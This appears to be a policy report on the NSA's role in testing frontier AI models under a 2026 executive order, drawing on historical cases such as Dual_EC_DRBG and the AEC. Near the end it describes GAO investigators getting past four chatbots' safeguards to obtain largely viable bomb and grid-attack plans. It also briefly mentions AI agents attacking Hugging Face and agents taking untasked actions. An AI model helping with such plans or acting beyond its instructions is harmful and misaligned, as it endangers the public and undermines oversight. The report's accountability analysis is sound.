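The law still required NIST to consult the NSA, and doing so could still be useful. Besides strengthening DES, the NSA had found a flaw in one of its own designs, SHA, a method of making digital fingerprints of files, and supplied a better version. *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015) describes how, from the late 1990s, the agency's defensive branch also worked quietly to improve the security of ordinary American communications. Dual_EC_DRBG seems to have had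 fairly few users, but Rivest, quoted in Threatpost, judged the damage to NIST's credibility "considerable". People also came to suspect standards that may have been sound.

### Foreign aid after 2002

The US Defense Department took on civilian aid work with no comparable secret purpose. Its share of official US development aid rose from about 6 per cent in 2002 to about 22 per cent in 2005, mainly because of the reconstruction of Iraq. The US Agency for International Development (USAID), the civilian agency that normally ran such projects, had cut its permanent staff from 15,000 during the Vietnam War to about 3,000 in the 1990s. It could not quickly send thousands of people into a war zone, and the army was already there.

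Military commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan controlled funds for roads, schools and wells. They could approve a small project in days, and troops could protect the workers. But a commander responsible for a violent district for a year had good reason to choose projects that would win local support quickly. A school also needs teachers and a budget after the soldiers leave, and providing those was not the commander's job.

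In July 2008 Robert Gates, the defence secretary, said that civilian institutions had been "chronically undermanned and underfunded" and that worries about a "creeping militarization" of foreign policy were not entirely unreasonable. He was an unusually credible witness because he was arguing against his own department's interests by asking Congress to give another department more money. The armed forces had inherited much of this work because nobody else could do it at that scale. They had not schemed to get it, as an NSA official said his agency had done in 1984.

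Some of the work returned to civilian agencies. USAID began a large recruitment drive in 2008, and the Pentagon's share of aid fell as spending in Iraq declined. But the Pentagon's role in training and equipping foreign armies grew. The State Department had traditionally controlled the money for this work. In 2006 Congress gave the Pentagon a temporary programme of its own, and ten years later it expanded the Pentagon's authority and made it permanent. USAID's added capacity did not last, because in 2025 the Trump administration dismantled the agency and moved what was left into the State Department. That was a political decision that had nothing to do with whether the agency could do its job.

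### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was a civilian body that did defence work, so the conflict between its duties arose inside one organisation. Congress created it in 1946 to take over the atomic bomb programme from the army, and it designed, tested and built nuclear weapons. In 1954 Congress also made it responsible for encouraging private companies to build nuclear power plants and for protecting the public from the risks.

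Those duties soon conflicted. In 1956 the AEC's advisory committee on reactor safety said it lacked enough information to be sure that a reactor planned near Detroit would be safe. The commission approved construction anyway and at first withheld the committee's letter. Congress responded in 1957 by establishing the committee in law and requiring it to publish its reports on reactors. The Detroit reactor partially melted down in 1966, though it released little radiation.

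Weapons testing created a similar conflict, because the AEC was supposed to judge the danger from tests that it carried out itself and considered vital to the country's defence. In the 1950s, fallout from tests in Nevada drifted over towns in Utah, and the AEC assured residents that they were in no danger. A federal judge ruled in 1984 that the government had negligently failed to warn them, although an appeals court later held that the law protected the government from being sued.

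In 1961 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) separated the staff who regulated reactors from those who promoted them, but both groups still answered to the same five commissioners. Public confidence continued to fall. In hearings that began in 1972, experts from the AEC's own laboratories questioned its rules for cooling a reactor in an emergency.

Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the safety of civilian reactors, and another agency, which soon became part of the Energy Department, took over weapons and research. The split gave the power industry an independent regulator. It did much less for people living near weapons factories, because the Energy Department still oversaw the safety of its own plants. Congress did not create an outside safety board for those plants until 1988, and that board can only make recommendations.

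### What the cases have in common

In each case the organisation let its other mission affect the civilian work. The NSA wanted to read foreign communications, commanders wanted quieter districts, and the AEC wanted weapons and power stations. None of this required bad faith. An aid project that built a school and calmed the district was a success by the army's standards, even if the school later closed.

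Formal responsibility also did little good without independent judgement. NIST had legal authority over its standards when it adopted Dual_EC_DRBG, and the AEC had full authority to refuse a reactor. Relying on the NSA made NIST more dependent on it, as relying on contractors can, because NIST had less reason to build skills it could borrow.

The cases differ most in how easily outsiders could see the damage. Anyone could visit an unfinished school, and families in Utah could see the dust, but outsiders could not tell whether P and Q concealed a secret number, and the agency best placed to know had a reason to stay silent. Aid also moved to the Pentagon largely because of two wars, so part of it could move back when they wound down, whereas computer security had no such end point. The AEC is the weakest evidence about defence bodies, because its reactor safety problem came mostly from promoting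 civilian power.

Civilian bodies regained the work only after someone intervened. Congress passed laws in 1974 and 1987, and NIST reformed its dealings with the NSA after a leak the NSA had tried to prevent. Parts of the old arrangement still survived in the 1989 memorandum, the Pentagon's training programmes and the weapons plants.

All three cases are well known because they caused controversy, but defence bodies have also served civilians well. The US military runs the GPS satellites, which most of the world's phones rely on. To deny enemies a precise signal, it made the civilian one less accurate until President Clinton ordered it to stop in 2000. But it did so openly, users knew roughly how large the error was, and engineers invented ways to correct it.

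## How did the NSA gain a central role in US model testing?

In 1984 President Reagan put the NSA's director in charge of security for government computers, including civilian ones, and Congress undid much of that three years later. In June 2026 President Trump signed EO 14409, which gave the director the narrower job of deciding which AI models are unusually capable of cyberattack. The order does not mention CAISI, the civilian centre that was already testing models for dangerous abilities.

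### The scramble after Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because the model was too good at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. The company shared a preview with 150 major players in cyber defence, hoping they could fix the flaws before attackers found them, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. That month the White House also removed Collin Burns as CAISI's director after four days.

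Some officials had wanted the military to lead AI testing even before this. In early May, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) described a plan for the Pentagon to run safety tests on AI systems that federal, state and local governments use. One of Axios' two sources said work on the plan began before Anthropic released Mythos. The plan covered the government's own use of AI, so it was not an early version of EO 14409, but it suggests that Mythos was not the only reason officials turned to the defence agencies.

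In May, White House officials told CAISI to take down its announcement of three new testing agreements while they finished the executive order, according to unnamed sources cited in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, the Hindustan Times' reprint of a Wall Street Journal report.

The NSA also wanted the new models for its own work. General Joshua Rudd leads both the NSA and Cyber Command, the part of the US military that fights in computer networks. That spring he set up a task force to find out how the two organisations could safely run commercial AI models on their most secret systems. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks* reports that most of the task force's technical expertise would come from the NSA's AI Security Center. The NSA therefore had its own AI specialists before the president gave it a part in testing.

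By mid-May, the intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department were at odds over who should evaluate models, the Washington Post reported. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) described the draft order as a sign that the administration preferred the intelligence agencies. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for those agencies not to have early access to models that could be used for hacking, but he also wanted the Commerce Department to have a role. An agency can have early access to a model without having the final say over how the government classifies it.

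### From 90 days to 30

Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, and the White House had already invited AI executives to the ceremony, according to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. He called off the signing hours beforehand, telling reporters he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser, reportedly led the opposition.

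The order that Trump signed on 2 June was nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May, according to *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) in the legal publication Lawfare. The lobbying firm BGR found two notable differences. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer shared it with others, and the signed order gave it 30. Some in the industry had wanted 14. The signed order also names the Commerce secretary among the people to consult, where the draft had named only the head of NIST.

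Sacks called the shorter period a "game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought Sacks had won a delay but "lost the war", since the government would still define which models were covered. The dispute did not change the NSA's role. Companies had mostly objected to how long the government would hold a model, and neither of the changes BGR identified affected who would judge it.

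### What section 3 of the order says

Section 3, which covers frontier models, gave the agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design the tests and a voluntary programme for developers.

| Step | Who acts | Who has to be consulted | Can the developer refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design the classified tests and the threshold | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA | The White House chief of staff, the president's science adviser, and the Commerce secretary through NIST | No, it has no part in this |
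| Determine that a model is "covered" | The NSA's director | The national cyber director, the science adviser, CISA's director and other Pentagon officials | It need not ask for a ruling, but it has no right to contest one |
| Examine the model for up to 30 days | "The Federal Government" | Nobody named | Yes |
| Choose the trusted partners who get the model next | The developer and the government together | Nobody named | Yes |

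The text on the White House website is ambiguous about who has the final say on the threshold. One sentence tells the three agencies to set it, and the next says that "such a determination" belongs to the NSA's director. Most readers, including BGR, take this to mean that the agencies set the threshold together and the director decides which models pass it. But the threshold is the only thing the first sentence tells anyone to "determine", so the director could claim the final word on that as well.

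The order counts the 30 days back from the day the developer shares the model with other trusted partners, so they also end earlier than many accounts suggest. Breaking Defense, for example, describes them as the period before publication. If a company planned to give a model to selected banks and hospitals on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 December, the government could have it from 1 September. The order would not require any particular gap between the two releases. Thirty days is reasonable by current standards, since METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5.

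The partners are meant to use the model for defence. Another part of the order directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

The order does not specify which agency should carry out the tests in those 30 days, and it gives the NSA no exclusive right to them. CAISI could therefore do some of them without any change to the text, though the NSA's director has the right to make the determination based on the tests.

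### A voluntary review and an involuntary label

The review is voluntary, although some descriptions of the order make it sound compulsory. Section 3 forbids reading it as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A developer can release a model without showing it to the government first, and the order sets no penalty for doing so. The order also gives the NSA no power to block a model that does badly.

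Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute think tank, objected that the label itself is not voluntary, because the NSA can call a model covered on the basis of a secret test that the developer can neither see nor contest. Under the order, officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", which supports his point. His objection is stronger for models already on the market, which the NSA can test like any other customer. If a company keeps an unreleased model to itself, the director would have little evidence for deciding whether it is covered. The order attaches no duties to the label, but a customer, an insurer or another agency might still treat a covered model differently.

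The ban on licensing is limited too, because it applies only to "this section" of the order, and a later section preserves agencies' existing legal powers. These include the Commerce Department's power over exports, which the department used on two of Anthropic's models the same month.

The order takes nothing away from CAISI and does not transfer its testing to the NSA. In June and again in July, people familiar with the centre told reporters that it was still testing models. However, the administration had stopped it from publishing the results.

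### CAISI stops publishing

Within about a week of the order, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing assessments of models while the administration put the order into effect. The Hindustan Times reprint calls the order a win for Cairncross and for Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, who had both pushed for evaluations to give more weight to security.

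Other officials resented this because they thought the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Some saw the halt as a bid by Cairncross and his allies for more control. CAISI also had support outside the government. OpenAI published a policy paper that month calling for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities, and the company's chief lobbyist praised the centre's testing. OpenAI had an interest in supporting CAISI, since it already had a relationship with the centre and could expect easier dealings with it than with an intelligence agency.

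A national security memorandum of 5 June also focused on security agencies. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) says the memorandum mainly aims to get advanced AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies more quickly, while protecting it from foreign theft. The memorandum's section on threats from AI names security officials but not CAISI.

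On 26 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, about the halt. In the letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), he praised the NSA's "world-class cybersecurity expertise" and asked that CAISI be allowed to work alongside the agency and to publish as far as possible. He argued that CAISI's public reports helped American researchers and warned businesses about weaknesses in Chinese models.

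Budd's examples make the halt harder to justify on grounds of secrecy. They were CAISI's reports, the latest published on 1 May, on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Anyone can download and test those models, although a report might still reveal how the government tests them.

The halt also seems to have outlasted its stated reason. The 60 days for designing the tests ended on 1 August, and a White House official had said by 3 August that the details were settled. That month, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. In November, the Associated Press found that CAISI still had not resumed them.

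CAISI still publishes guidance. On 16 October it issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take. It wrote them with CISA and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center, which is apparently the AI Security Center under a new name. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* lists some of the advice. Developers should give agents only the access they need, restrict them to approved network addresses and check that every safeguard works before restarting them. The guidance also calls for companies to report incidents and near misses to both CAISI and the NSA. So the two agencies can work together as equals, at least on voluntary guidance.

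### The export controls on Anthropic's models

In June the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which forced the company to withdraw both. Anthropic restored Fable 5 around the start of July, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and the administration later lifted the remaining restrictions. OpenAI meanwhile agreed to give government-approved partners its GPT-5.6 models before releasing them publicly in July. This arrangement resembled the trusted-partner stage of EO 14409, although the programme was still weeks from being ready.

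Although CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, its work seems to have had little influence. Transformer cites a Politico list of seven officials in the first discussions, which included Cairncross, Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and several White House aides, but nobody from CAISI. Chris Fall, then the centre's director, held technical meetings with Anthropic and other officials the following Monday. Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, pressed the Commerce Department to help Anthropic reopen access, while another economic adviser argued for terms closer to what Sacks wanted.

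Nobody on the list came from the NSA either, and Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* reports that parts of the agency temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 as a result of the decision. The NSA and the civilian agency both had technical staff who understood the models, but a small group close to the president made the decision. It is therefore hard to see the episode as an intelligence agency taking over from a civilian one.

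These events also changed what "voluntary" means in practice, because a company that declines to show the NSA a model now knows that the government can restrict the model by other means. There is no public evidence that anyone has threatened a developer with export controls for refusing, but a company planning a release worth billions of dollars would have to consider that possibility.

### The August framework

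In early August the White House briefed the major developers on the testing programme but did not publish the framework. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described the safety measures under discussion as secret and reported that lawmakers were attacking the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy. Much of what is known about the framework concerns its exclusion of open-weight models, which officials disclosed to developers, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026).

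Excluding open models fits the administration's trade policy. On the day of the announcement, Cairncross told a security conference that he wanted American open-source AI to be the world's first choice. But testing before release is more valuable for open models than for closed ones, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas a developer can withdraw a closed model or add filters if someone finds a problem later. UK AISI found that open models lagged leading closed ones by only four to seven months in hacking. The programme may therefore check for a dangerous ability in one company's closed model and miss it in another company's open model a few months later.

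CAISI could help fill the gap because it can test downloadable models without a company's permission. It tested DeepSeek's models this way and published reports on them until the administration stopped it from doing so.

Cairncross defended the voluntary approach by arguing that formal regulation would be "obsolete 48 hours" after officials finished writing it. He preferred flexible information sharing between the government and companies. A rule that listed particular tests would age quickly, but a law could require companies to give evaluators access and let the evaluators choose the tests, as EU law does.

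On 27 August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an intelligence conference, "We want access to all the models". He said the agency was having many conversations with developers but did not name them. Defense One notes that "access" could mean, for example, using a model through a company's own service, running it inside a government network or using it to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba did not say whether any developer had given the NSA an unreleased model, or whether the voluntary programme was fully running.

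The NSA already had access to Mythos. According to the New York Times, as cited by Defense One, the agency was using versions of the model experimentally to test the defences of US military networks and studying how well it found weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. It did this under special arrangements with Anthropic while its parent department, the Pentagon, was fighting the company in court over limits on military use of its models. The agency that decides whether a model is dangerous therefore also wants to use the abilities that could make it dangerous.

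### An intelligence chief takes the lead

CAISI had meanwhile lost another director. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported Fall's resignation on 21 July, less than two weeks before the agencies' deadline to design the new tests.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, using the term he had ordered federal agencies to adopt in place of "artificial intelligence". Its chair is Jay Clayton, who has overseen the country's intelligence agencies as director of national intelligence since August. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. None of the four leaders comes from the Commerce Department. Bessent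 and Vice President Vance are also members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026).

The Force has 120 days to report to the president and Wiles. The deadline would be the beginning of February 2027 if counted from the announcement, but the period may run from a later formal charter. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes a remit that includes risks to banks, energy, transport and the water supply, as well as civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the danger of too much regulation. According to media reports, the charter also directs the Force to consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards. Such a requirement would go further than anything in EO 14409.

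Clayton's Force coordinates policy and writes a report. Nothing in its known remit lets it test a model or overrule the NSA's director, so his appointment does not give the intelligence agencies control of testing. Clayton used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, and has cited the way it and the Federal Reserve manage risk as a guide for AI. But Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*, citing the Washington Post, reports that the intelligence agencies had been seeking a larger role in evaluating models, and one of their own chiefs will now oversee the president's advice on that question. Democratic Representative Lori Trahan objected that the initiative has no lasting strategy backed by Congress.

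On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force to coordinate investigations and prosecutions involving AI. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes it as the department's main point of contact with Clayton's group. The task force pursues people who misuse AI, and its published aims don't include evaluating models.

Three days later, the Associated Press reported that CAISI's officials had been asked to answer informally to a White House office, which it did not name. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre. Its statement referred instead to the Super Intelligence Force and a report on AI's risks that Trump had commissioned from his council of science advisers.

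An informal reporting line is hard for Congress or the public to examine. Formally, CAISI's acting director still answers to the Commerce secretary, and Congress can question both of them about CAISI's work. If a White House aide asks CAISI to drop a test, there may be no record of it. The same arrangement could get CAISI's findings to the president's advisers faster, which might have helped in June. The two former officials who described the arrangement did not say that anyone had altered a finding.

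### Why the NSA and not CAISI?

CAISI's lack of capacity is a plausible reason for bringing in the NSA. CAISI has perhaps 30 people and no permanent director. A threshold for dangerous hacking ability should also account for which flaws foreign governments already know about and which defences they can defeat, and much of that information is secret. OpenAI's June paper, *A blueprint for a federal framework*, lists classified intelligence and secure computing among the things only the federal government can supply. This supports testing by government but not specifically by the NSA, and OpenAI wanted a stronger CAISI to do more of the testing.

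Limited capacity alone does not explain other parts of the order well. CAISI's agreements already allowed tests in classified settings, with evaluators from other agencies taking part. If CAISI's small size was the problem, the president could have told the NSA to lend it staff and secret data, or at least made NIST, which employs the government's civilian testers, a joint leader of the work. He instead chose the Treasury, which is responsible for the security of the financial system but is not known for testing AI models. Treasury Secretary Bessent had pushed for the order.

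The rivalry among officials is more direct evidence that giving the NSA this role was a political choice. Some officials believed at the time that the order duplicated CAISI's work, and the intelligence agencies had spent weeks competing with the Commerce Department for control of it. But most of this evidence comes from unnamed people, some of whom were on the losing side. Cairncross and Bessent may also have sincerely believed that the country needed more secrecy after Mythos, in which case the choice was still political but not simply an attempt to gain power.

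Officials who discussed Burns's removal with reporters linked it to the administration's feud with Anthropic, his former employer, and not to any plan for the NSA, which makes it weaker evidence of such a plan. It does show that the White House was willing to weaken CAISI for reasons unrelated to its work. It may also have made CAISI less able to defend its role in May, when its new director had been in the job for only a few weeks.

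In the export-control decisions, access to the president mattered more than any agency's technical findings. Those decisions don't explain why he picked the NSA for the order, but they suggest that the administration wasn't simply looking for the most capable tester. If it had been, it would presumably have made more use of the tests it already had.

The evidence suggests that the NSA gained a place in the testing because of its knowledge, and that politics better explains why its director has the final say and why CAISI cannot publish. The officials' own papers would be better evidence, but none have been released, whereas papers on the 1984 directive have. Congress may obtain some. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the Democratic majorities elected in November will investigate the AI companies' conduct over the past two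 years. The companies' correspondence with Cairncross and Bessent would be an obvious request.

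## What is gained and lost when a defence body does the testing?

The NSA could be the right agency to judge models even if its director was put in charge of that work for political reasons. It knows about foreign hacking, and it has the cleared staff, guarded buildings and classified networks that CAISI would have to borrow or build.

### The case for a defence evaluator

UK AISI could not say how Mythos Preview would perform against a well-defended network, because its simulated networks had no active defenders. Intelligence agencies can test models on real networks. In *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, an Associated Press report published by KIRO 7, an unnamed US official says the model found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government systems when Anthropic and the intelligence agencies tested it on them. A private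 evaluator could not have run that test without access to the government's secrets, and publishing the details before the agencies fixed the flaws would have helped hostile governments.

Secrecy also protects the test. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, criticises the NSA's role but explains why the government would classify the benchmark. Adversaries who studied it might work out which exploits the government can and can't detect.

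Defence bodies also tend to have more money. The NSA's budget is secret, but a document leaked by Edward Snowden put it at nearly $11 billion for 2013, about a thousand times what Congress gave CAISI for 2026. Testing AI models would take a tiny share of such a budget.

### What the nuclear agency did with Anthropic

A tester cannot judge whether a model's answer about bomb design is dangerous without knowing whether it is correct, and many of the correct answers are secret. American law treats much of this information as secret as soon as it exists, whoever produces it, so a developer that tested its model thoroughly on its own could end up with answers its staff may not legally keep.

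Anthropic built a classifier using warning signs it got from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which had been testing the company's models since 2024. The classifier sorts conversations about nuclear topics into worrying and harmless ones. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that it had sorted 96 per cent of invented conversations correctly, missing about 5 per cent of the worrying ones and raising no false alarms. The company had also begun using it on real conversations with Claude. Its accuracy on those could be lower, because people who want to hide their purpose may be harder to catch than the invented users.

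The NNSA contributed weapons knowledge that only it had. That knowledge stayed secret, but Anthropic could still tell the public what the classifier did and how well it worked. The agency had no power to decide whether Anthropic could release a model, and the company remained responsible for the product.

It is unclear whether the nuclear tests have continued since President Trump's February 2026 order against using Anthropic's technology. If they stopped, the government gave up a check on one of the most serious risks because of an unrelated dispute.

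### Dangers outside the test

Hickok objects that EO 14409 focuses only on cyber risks and leaves out public safety, privacy and civil liberties.

The order's defenders can argue that it has the NSA test for the danger it understands best and leaves other agencies free to test for the rest. The NSA would be a poor judge of biological risks or loss of control, about which it has no comparable secret knowledge. But the argument depends on someone else running the other tests and being able to report the results, and the administration has stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. Customers could also take a ruling that a model is not "covered" to mean that it is safe.

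### One agency with both jobs

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. If the director set the threshold so high that it covered only models able to break into a military network, a model that could shut down a hospital would not be covered. Each ruling would apply the threshold correctly, but outsiders would have no way to find out that the threshold itself was wrong.

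Regulators often both write rules and apply them, as the FAA does when it certifies an airliner. The FAA publishes its rules, so engineers can criticise them and a manufacturer can challenge a decision in court. The stronger objection to the NSA's role is therefore that it combines the two jobs in secret, although on most readings of EO 14409 it shares the work of setting the threshold with the Treasury and CISA. The Federation of American Scientists proposes adding outside assessors with security clearances, who could check the threshold without making it public.

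### An interest in leaving flaws open

If a hospital uses a model such as Mythos to find and fix a weakness in its computers, then reports the weakness to the manufacturer, the NSA may lose a way into a foreign network that runs the same software. The agency could therefore benefit if fewer organisations got early access to such models.

Defence bodies have kept dangerous flaws secret before. For years the NSA exploited a weakness in Microsoft Windows. It told Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen its hacking tool, and Microsoft released a fix in March 2017. Two months later, criminals or hostile agents used the stolen tool in WannaCry, an attack that spread to about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals, where many computers still lacked the fix.

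But the NSA also has to protect American systems, and it said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91 per cent of the flaws that went through its internal review. The figure does not measure how long the agency used those flaws before disclosing them. Since 2017 a published policy has required several agencies, including the Commerce Department, to weigh keeping a flaw secret against telling the manufacturer.

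EO 14409 contains no similar procedure for choosing the "trusted partners" who get early access to a model that finds flaws, and it doesn't specify the NSA's role in choosing them. The Dual_EC_DRBG affair is a reason not to rely on the agency's own assurance that its two missions haven't conflicted.

### The lawsuit over the secret framework

Hickok also complains that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress, and that researchers and journalists can't see the benchmark or the results. In The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026), Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute accepts that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but sees "no good reason to hide how the program works."

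According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), a White House official acknowledged in August that the voluntary framework for reviewing models was unclassified but said the White House would not necessarily "broadcast" it to everyone. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) found it unclear even whether foreign governments could become trusted partners.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the records on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act. It sued on 1 September after receiving none. The defendants are the Office of the National Cyber Director, the president's science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. The group wants the framework's text, its legal basis, the names of its participants and the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for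 software flaws. It is not asking for the classified benchmarks.

The complaint argues that a slow answer would be of little use because developers release new models every few weeks or months. It also points out that outside evaluators can't tell whether the government tests for the kind of behaviour that led OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. Advocates made a similar request for openness in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

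In September the two sides agreed on a narrower request. On 30 October the government refused all of it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index of 30 records, 60 pages in total, that the government withheld in full. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal. The records consist of:

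- the framework itself, seven pages long and dated 31 July
- a draft executive order from 24 May, which the government offers as the record of its legal authority
- 28 messages to AI companies, sent between June and September, that identify the trusted partners for a covered model

The government claims that releasing the records could damage national security, reveal companies' confidential customer lists or expose private discussions among the president's advisers and lawyers. The national security exemption applies only to classified information, yet the government now uses it for the framework, which the official said in August was unclassified. Someone may have classified the document later, which the rules sometimes allow, or the official may have been wrong.

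The messages to companies are also relevant to the worry about the NSA's interest in software flaws. The companies had sent their customer lists to the national cyber director's office, which suggests the office had a large part in approving the partners. But Protect Democracy did not sue the NSA, so the index can't show how much influence the agency had. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the government's reasons in the documents it reviewed.

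### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which is also a major customer for AI. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that four AI companies, including Anthropic, signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with the department in July 2025. Dawn's *Anthropic takes US govt to court over 'security risk' designation* reports that Claude was the only frontier model running on the department's classified systems when the dispute began.

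The department wanted permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic asked for two exceptions, the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The talks broke down, and on 27 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that usually applies to firms from hostile countries. He issued the formal decision four days later. OpenAI won a defence contract within hours of Anthropic's refusal.

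Hegseth issued designations under two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. In August a California court ruled that one designation was invalid and an unconstitutional attempt to punish the company for its public statements, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the court to reconsider in October. Seventeen former national security officials supported the company in a filing described in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, arguing that Hegseth had made his decision before finding reasons for it. The company's challenge was still pending in mid-November.

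Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the court relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The Department of War feared that a refusal during a military operation could cost lives. A safety evaluator might count some of those refusals as successes, but one who works for the department could come under pressure to count them as defects.

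That pressure may matter little for the NSA's present task, which is to judge a model's capabilities and not its safeguards. The NSA also kept using Mythos while the department was in court against Anthropic, so it does not follow the department in everything. There is no public evidence that the dispute influenced a ruling on a covered model, although secrecy would make such evidence hard to find.

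Civilian agencies also buy AI models, and Trump's February order applied to them too. But the Defense Department went further and punished a company over its terms of use. A developer would have to consider that before complaining about an NSA ruling.

### Who can check a classified evaluator?

The public can't repeat a secret test, but several bodies can see at least part of the NSA's work.

| Who checks | What it can see | Main weakness |
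|---|---|---|
| Congress's intelligence committees | Secret briefings and documents | Few technical staff, and members can't discuss much in public |
| The NSA's inspector general | The agency's records and employees | Can recommend changes but not order them |
| GAO | Records of most federal agencies | Intelligence agencies have often resisted its audits |
| Federal courts | Records at issue in a lawsuit | Judges usually defer to the government on national security |
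| The developer | Its own model and any results the NSA shares | Has no right to see the benchmark |

Hickok notes that the order gives GAO no role. GAO can still begin an audit because its authority comes from Congress, but it would need access to classified records and people who could understand them. The inspector general has better access but belongs to the agency under review. Neither routinely reruns technical tests, so they are more likely to discover that the NSA broke a procedure than that it chose a bad threshold.

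UK AISI could provide an indirect check because it tests many of the same models and publishes some of the results. If it found that a model was unusually good at hacking, but the NSA had ruled that the model was not covered, Congress could ask about that specific decision. Congress would need to know about both the finding and the ruling.

### GAO tests four chatbots

GAO usually audits government agencies, but in spring 2026 its own staff tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the developers. Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat from New Hampshire, had requested the work. GAO released its 61-page report on 18 November, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings*.

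The investigators chose four widely used American products based on surveys and web traffic. They tested each product once, randomly assigning two to a scenario about a bomb meant to kill many people and two to an attack on the electricity grid. The safeguards on all four responded at some point, for example by refusing a request, but the investigators got past them and obtained usable information within 12 hours. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that outside experts reviewed the results and confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the grid attack would have an effect.

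GAO called the plans "largely viable". IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reports that they also contained mistakes, including inaccurate maps and an attack date that did not match the intended event. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing ended.

The developers criticised the design. Anthropic objected that GAO had not compared the chatbots with ordinary sources such as web searches, and so could not measure how much the chatbots had helped. GAO agreed that such a comparison would be useful but said it was outside the scope of the work. MeriTalk reports that GAO also agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance and that the results could not be used to rank the products.

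OpenAI argued that GAO's report did not clearly separate ChatGPT's contributions from those of the investigators, who had also used outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI later ran the requests behind 325 of the responses through GPT-6 Astra and said the newer model generally refused more often or gave safer answers. The report includes no independent verification of this claim. Google also said GAO had tested earlier models. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it applies different moderation to paid American accounts, the kind GAO used, because it considers them less risky.

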